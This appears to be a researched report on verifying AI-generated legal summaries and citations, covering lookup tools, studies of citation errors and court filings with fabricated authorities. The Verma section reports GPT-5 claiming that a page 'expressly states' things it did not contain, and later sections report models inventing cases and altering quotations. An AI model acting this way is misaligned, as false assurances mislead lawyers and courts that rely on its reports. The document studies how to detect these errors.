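| Marsh requires a company to take "all reasonable steps" to point out a harsh term. | Paragraph 19 doesn't contain the word "all", which makes the duty stricter. | Text search |
| If the company fails to do so, none of the contract's terms bind the customer (paragraph 19). | Paragraph 19 covers only unusually harsh terms. | Careful reading |
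| A signature shows that the customer has read the terms (paragraph 12). | This is Denby's argument. | Section headings, then careful reading |
| Storage companies must therefore point out harsh terms. | Marsh is no longer good law. | Lookup, once someone has recorded the overruling |

A verifier that compares the summary with the judgment could catch the first four errors but not the last. The judgment supports the sentence about the duty to point out harsh terms, even though that sentence misstates the law in 2026. One remedy is to date such statements, because "In 2024, the court applied Marsh" remains true even if a higher court later overrules Marsh.

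### Looking up authorities

Free Law Project, an American non-profit, runs CourtListener, a free database of court opinions. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes its Citation Lookup tool, which opens the case a citation points to. If someone pastes in a passage with several citations, the tool looks up only the first. A separate service for developers checks every citation in a document against more than 18 million in the database and flags those it can't find. Citation Lookup would expose Teale, but it doesn't show whether a real case supports the point it is cited for. Hicks says checking that still takes a careful read.

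A citation can also give the location of a real case but the wrong name. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, a language model cited "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348", but the case at that location is Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co. A lookup therefore has to compare the case name as well as the citation numbers.

A case can be real even if a search fails to find it. The same study included 132 genuine citations that returned no result on CourtListener. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as errors and GPT-5 flagged 25.0%. GPT-5 did better because it searched elsewhere before deciding, and it confirmed 40 of the citations that way.

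A summary of a single judgment needs a much smaller lookup. Its authorities should all come from the judgment, so a program can search the judgment itself. Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgments to Issues*, used this method on decisions of the Italian tax courts. DeepSeek V3, an inexpensive language model, processed 328,605 decisions for about $1,150. It split each one into the legal questions that the judge had decided, and for each question it recorded:

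- the question and its outcome;
- the relevant facts;
- the authorities, with reasons for citing the main ones;
- the judge's reasoning;
- a summary of about 100 words.

For longer judgments, the model first listed the questions with their outcomes and summaries. It then reread the judgment once for each question to extract the facts, authorities and reasoning. In one example, the question is whether a new snail farm could reclaim the tax on a tractor before it had begun to produce anything. (It could.)

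A program then looks for each authority in the judgment and keeps it if any of three searches succeeds:

1. It searches for the citation's text, ignoring capitals, spaces and punctuation.
2. It converts the citations in the list and in the judgment to standard identifiers and compares them.
3. It searches for the authority's number and then for its year within 100 characters of the number.

General principles, such as proportionality, have no number or year. The program keeps a principle only if its name appears both in the judgment and on a list of 182 principles that two tax-law experts drew up.

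The experts checked the results for 50 judgments and counted 31 of the model's 264 citations as invented. The program removed 29 of these, along with 7 of the 233 valid ones. The two it missed had a number and year that appear in the judgment, but named the wrong court. The count of 31 somewhat overstates the problem, because 12 were phrases that appear in the judgment but aren't recognised legal principles. The other 19, about 7% of all citations, did not appear in the judgment.

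The program checks only the list of authorities, so an invented case could still appear in the summary text. In the snail-farm example, the summary refers to Article 30 of a tax decree, while the list has only Articles 4 and 5 of that decree. Article 30 may well be in the judgment, but the program didn't check that. Anyone who adopts the method should also run it on the summary text.

### Exact quotations and small details

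A text search is also the best check on quotations, if it requires exactly the same words. Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Detail Hallucinations in Long-Context Regulatory Understanding via Targeted Preference Optimization*, show how much a small change can matter. Their benchmark, DetailBench, covers five kinds of altered detail in safety and environmental regulations.

| Detail | In the source | After the error |
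|---|---|---|
| Threshold | At most 70 MPa of pressure | At most 75 MPa |
| Unit | 70 MPa | 70 bar, which is a tenth of the pressure |
| Scope | Stationary storage | All storage systems |
| Strength of the duty | Operators shall hold a certificate | Operators should hold a certificate |
| Condition | Applies when pressure exceeds 50 MPa | No condition |

The summary of the Harlow judgment makes a scope error by extending a rule about harsh terms to every term in the contract.

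Models taking the test had to decide whether something complied with the rules, extract the relevant requirements and quote the source for each. A quotation counted as matching if it was word for word or scored at least 0.9 on BERTScore, which uses a language model to measure how similar two texts are in meaning. The BERTScore threshold is too lenient for legal text, because a long sentence with "should" in place of "shall" would probably score above 0.9, even though the change turns a duty into advice.

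Liu and colleagues then trained models by preference optimization. In each pair of responses, the worse one was a copy of the better one with one detail changed. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the share of wrong details fell from 28% to 11%, compared with 15% after training on ordinary pairs. The share of quotations that matched under the lenient test rose from 35% to 68%.

After training, the model still made more errors in longer inputs, getting 8% of details wrong at 8,000 to 16,000 tokens and 15% at 32,000 to 64,000. The figures may not hold for other regulations, because 150 of the 322 documents were synthetic and the team reconstructed some of the Chinese standards from published outlines. The training also targeted the same five kinds of error as the test.

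### Whether the passage supports the proposition

Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, tested whether language models can tell when a real authority doesn't support the point it's cited for. Each model received a paragraph from an American court opinion or legal brief with one citation marked, along with the text of the cited page, or of the whole case if the citation gave no page. Verma created errors by substituting an unrelated case, substituting another case cited earlier in the same opinion, or keeping the case and changing only the page. The table gives catch rates and false-flag rates for court opinions, in percent.

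| Model | Unrelated case | Case from the same opinion | Wrong page | False-flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.2 | 81.2 | 36.5 | 4.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.8 | 93.0 | 44.3 | 7.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7 | 88.5 | 56.3 | 11.0 |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 99.8 | 90.3 | 59.8 | 13.1 |
| GPT-4o | 99.8 | 91.6 | 60.6 | 34.9 |

The models easily recognised a case on a different subject but often accepted a page on the right subject that didn't support the point. In one example, the citation was for a quotation about reading statements in context, but the page GPT-5 received was about competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and justified its verdict with a sentence that wasn't on the page. In about two-thirds of the wrong-page errors it missed, GPT-5 wrote that the page "expressly states" or "explicitly says" something that wasn't there, which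 could easily mislead a busy lawyer.

A text search would have caught many of these errors. When a citation that GPT-5 wrongly accepted included a quotation, the quoted words were missing from the page 92% of the time. It therefore makes sense to start with exact checks, which need little computation, and use a language model only for what remains.

A wrong page number is a milder error than a wrong case, because the case may support the point on another page. Some of the constructed errors may also have been valid citations by chance. When three legal analysts labelled small samples, they agreed with the intended labels 84% to 88% of the time. But the models had the text of the page, and their mistakes show that they often didn't compare the proposition closely with it.

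Verma also tried more detailed instructions, which told the models to look for quoted words and not to accept a page merely because it was on the right topic. The models then caught 10 to 28 percentage points more of the wrong pages in court opinions, but they also wrongly flagged 1 to 25 points more of the valid citations. Verma concludes that the models became more sceptical without becoming more selective. That is true of Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose false-flag rate rose more than its catch rate, but Claude Opus 4.6 did become more selective. It caught 15 points more of the errors and wrongly flagged only 1 point more of the valid citations. If 10% of citations had the wrong page, about 53% of Claude's flags would be correct, though it would still miss nearly half of the errors.

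*Who Checks the Citations?* tested models that had to find the cited cases themselves. GPT-5 with search tools caught 83% of misrepresented cases and 95% of altered quotations, but only 53% of wrong page numbers. Part of the difficulty was that about a fifth of the opinions the models retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. GPT-5 caught 84% of all the errors, but only 41% of its flags were correct. Claude Opus 4.8, working in the Claude Code program, caught 63% of the errors, and 76% of its flags were correct.

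Piccioli and colleagues' experts found the same kind of error in a task closer to summarizing. They judged about 80% of DeepSeek's reasons for citing an authority faithful to how the judge had used it. They did not judge the other 20% or so faithful, even though the citations themselves could pass every lookup.

### The court's ruling or someone else's argument

A verifier can confirm that a passage supports a sentence without checking who is speaking. "A signature shows that the customer has read the terms" matches paragraph 12 almost word for word, so it could score perfectly on citation recall and precision. The simplest remedy is to rewrite the claim to name the implied speaker before checking it. The claim then becomes "The court held that a signature shows that the customer has read the terms," which paragraph 12 doesn't support.

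Section headings also help. Piccioli and colleagues compared three ways of listing a judgment's authorities: a citation-finding program run on the full text, the same program run only on the section with the judge's reasoning, and the language model's list after filtering. They then checked which authorities the experts considered relevant to the decision.

| Method | Listed authorities that were relevant | Relevant authorities found |
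|---|---|---|
| Program, full judgment | 58% / 40% | 96% / 88% |
| Program, reasoning section only | 81% / 54% | 96% / 88% |
| Language model | 88% / 75% | 77% / 78% |

The two figures in each cell compare the list with the first and second experts' choices, respectively. Leaving out the parties' submissions removed many irrelevant authorities without losing a relevant one. But the program recognised the heading of the reasoning section in only 39 of the 50 judgments, and the comparison covers 31 judgments.

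Headings don't always show whether a passage states the court's holding, because judges often restate a party's argument within their own reasoning before rejecting it. Judges also make remarks that aren't necessary to the decision and don't bind later courts, and telling these from the holding can require legal training. Dissents are usually labeled, but a search program that cuts the judgment into passages can separate Judge Pell's words from his name. A verifier should therefore store the speaker with each passage, much as VeriFact stores the type of author with each fact from a patient's record.

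### Whether the authority is still good law

*Validate Your Authority* (2026) lists three ways later courts can weaken a case: a higher court can overrule it, another court can criticise its reasoning, or a court can "distinguish" it by finding that it doesn't apply to different facts. Commercial services called citators, such as Shepard's and KeyCite, employ legal editors to record these events. When a lawyer looks up a case in a citator, the answer depends on someone having read and interpreted the later decisions.

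These services require paid subscriptions. Free Law Project is building a free citator and testing it against a benchmark that more than 80 volunteer legal experts helped to create, but it wasn't ready in November 2026. Until it is ready, someone who finds a case on CourtListener has to check elsewhere whether it is still good law. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) cites an estimate that higher courts later reverse about 7.8% of lower-court decisions, and calls automatic detection of overturned cases an unsolved research problem.

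An incomplete record of which documents have been replaced can be worse for a verifier than no record. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether LLM judges could tell if cited documents were still in force. With a correct record of replacements, the judges did nearly as well as a simple lookup. When the researchers deleted some replacements from the record, the judges caught markedly fewer of the affected citations than they had from the texts alone, even when the record stated, truthfully, only that it listed no replacement. When a label warned that the record was unverified or incomplete, three of the four judges largely returned to their results from the texts alone, including the false alarms. A verifier that uses a free or partial citator should therefore receive a clear warning about gaps.

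### What the Italian summaries left out

None of the five checks detects omissions. In Piccioli and colleagues' study, two experts with doctorates in tax law listed the legal questions in each judgment before seeing the model's list. They accepted 74 of the model's 78 questions, but the model had found only 70% of the questions on one expert's list and 82% of those on the other's, partly because it was instructed to list the one or two main questions.

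The summaries still averaged 4.74 out of 5 for correctness and 4.85 for completeness. The completeness mark covers only the question a summary is about, so it doesn't fall when the model misses another question. In 2023, Huihui Xu and Kevin Ashley proposed a stricter standard, that a summary should address every legal issue in the judgment.

The model's output also changed between runs with identical settings. Two runs divided only 30 of the 50 judgments into the same questions. For the questions the two runs shared, their lists of authorities had an F1 agreement of 73%, compared with 97% between the two experts. Some of that difference comes from invented citations, which the filter hadn't yet removed. An expert's approval of one summary is therefore weak evidence about the next one the model writes of the same judgment.

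### What court filings show

Much of the public evidence about legal errors comes from filings, the documents that lawyers and litigants submit to courts. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about AI-fabricated material. According to Hicks, it had more than 2,000 entries by November 2026, over 800 of them involving licensed lawyers. The database includes only errors that someone noticed, and an invented case is easier to notice than a real case that doesn't support the point it is cited for, so the database can't show which kind of error is more common.

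In Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue, a trademark dispute in New York, 14 of the 60 cases a lawyer cited in one brief didn't exist. The lawyer said he had put the brief through three rounds of AI review, but he never checked the citations himself, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026). After more false citations in later filings, the judge ruled against his client by default. Looking up the 60 citations before filing the brief would probably have exposed the invented ones.

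Asking a chatbot to fix its own errors is no safer. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana lawyer whose clerk found fabricated quotations in a draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that misrepresented earlier rulings or didn't appear in them.

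Specialised products reduce these risks but don't remove them. The best-known test is *Hallucination-Free?*, a 2024 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford. The Daily Record's *As AI hallucinations hit court filings* cites Stanford research in which specialised legal tools fell short about 17% of the time. Those products have changed since, so the figure is mainly of historical interest. Hicks describes a newer test by the legal AI vendor Harvey, in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside. That test covered AI-written briefs, so its results aren't comparable with the Stanford figure.

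Error rates for court filings don't carry over to summaries. The author of a brief can cite any case, and a chatbot may write the citations from memory. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, GPT-5.1 invented or misnamed 6.6% of the cases it cited from memory when drafting legal documents. A summarizer is given the judgment and should cite only authorities that appear in it, so invented ones are less likely and easier to catch. But confusing the court's ruling with a party's argument is a greater danger in a summary, because the judgment contains both.

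AI tools seem to alter quotations even when they are only editing. The Daily Record reports that a Maryland law firm found its cases in Westlaw, a commercial database, and then used an AI tool to edit its briefs. According to the firm, the tool introduced errors into the quotations. The quotations in an AI-written summary therefore need to be searched for in the source text again after every revision, even if an earlier draft passed.
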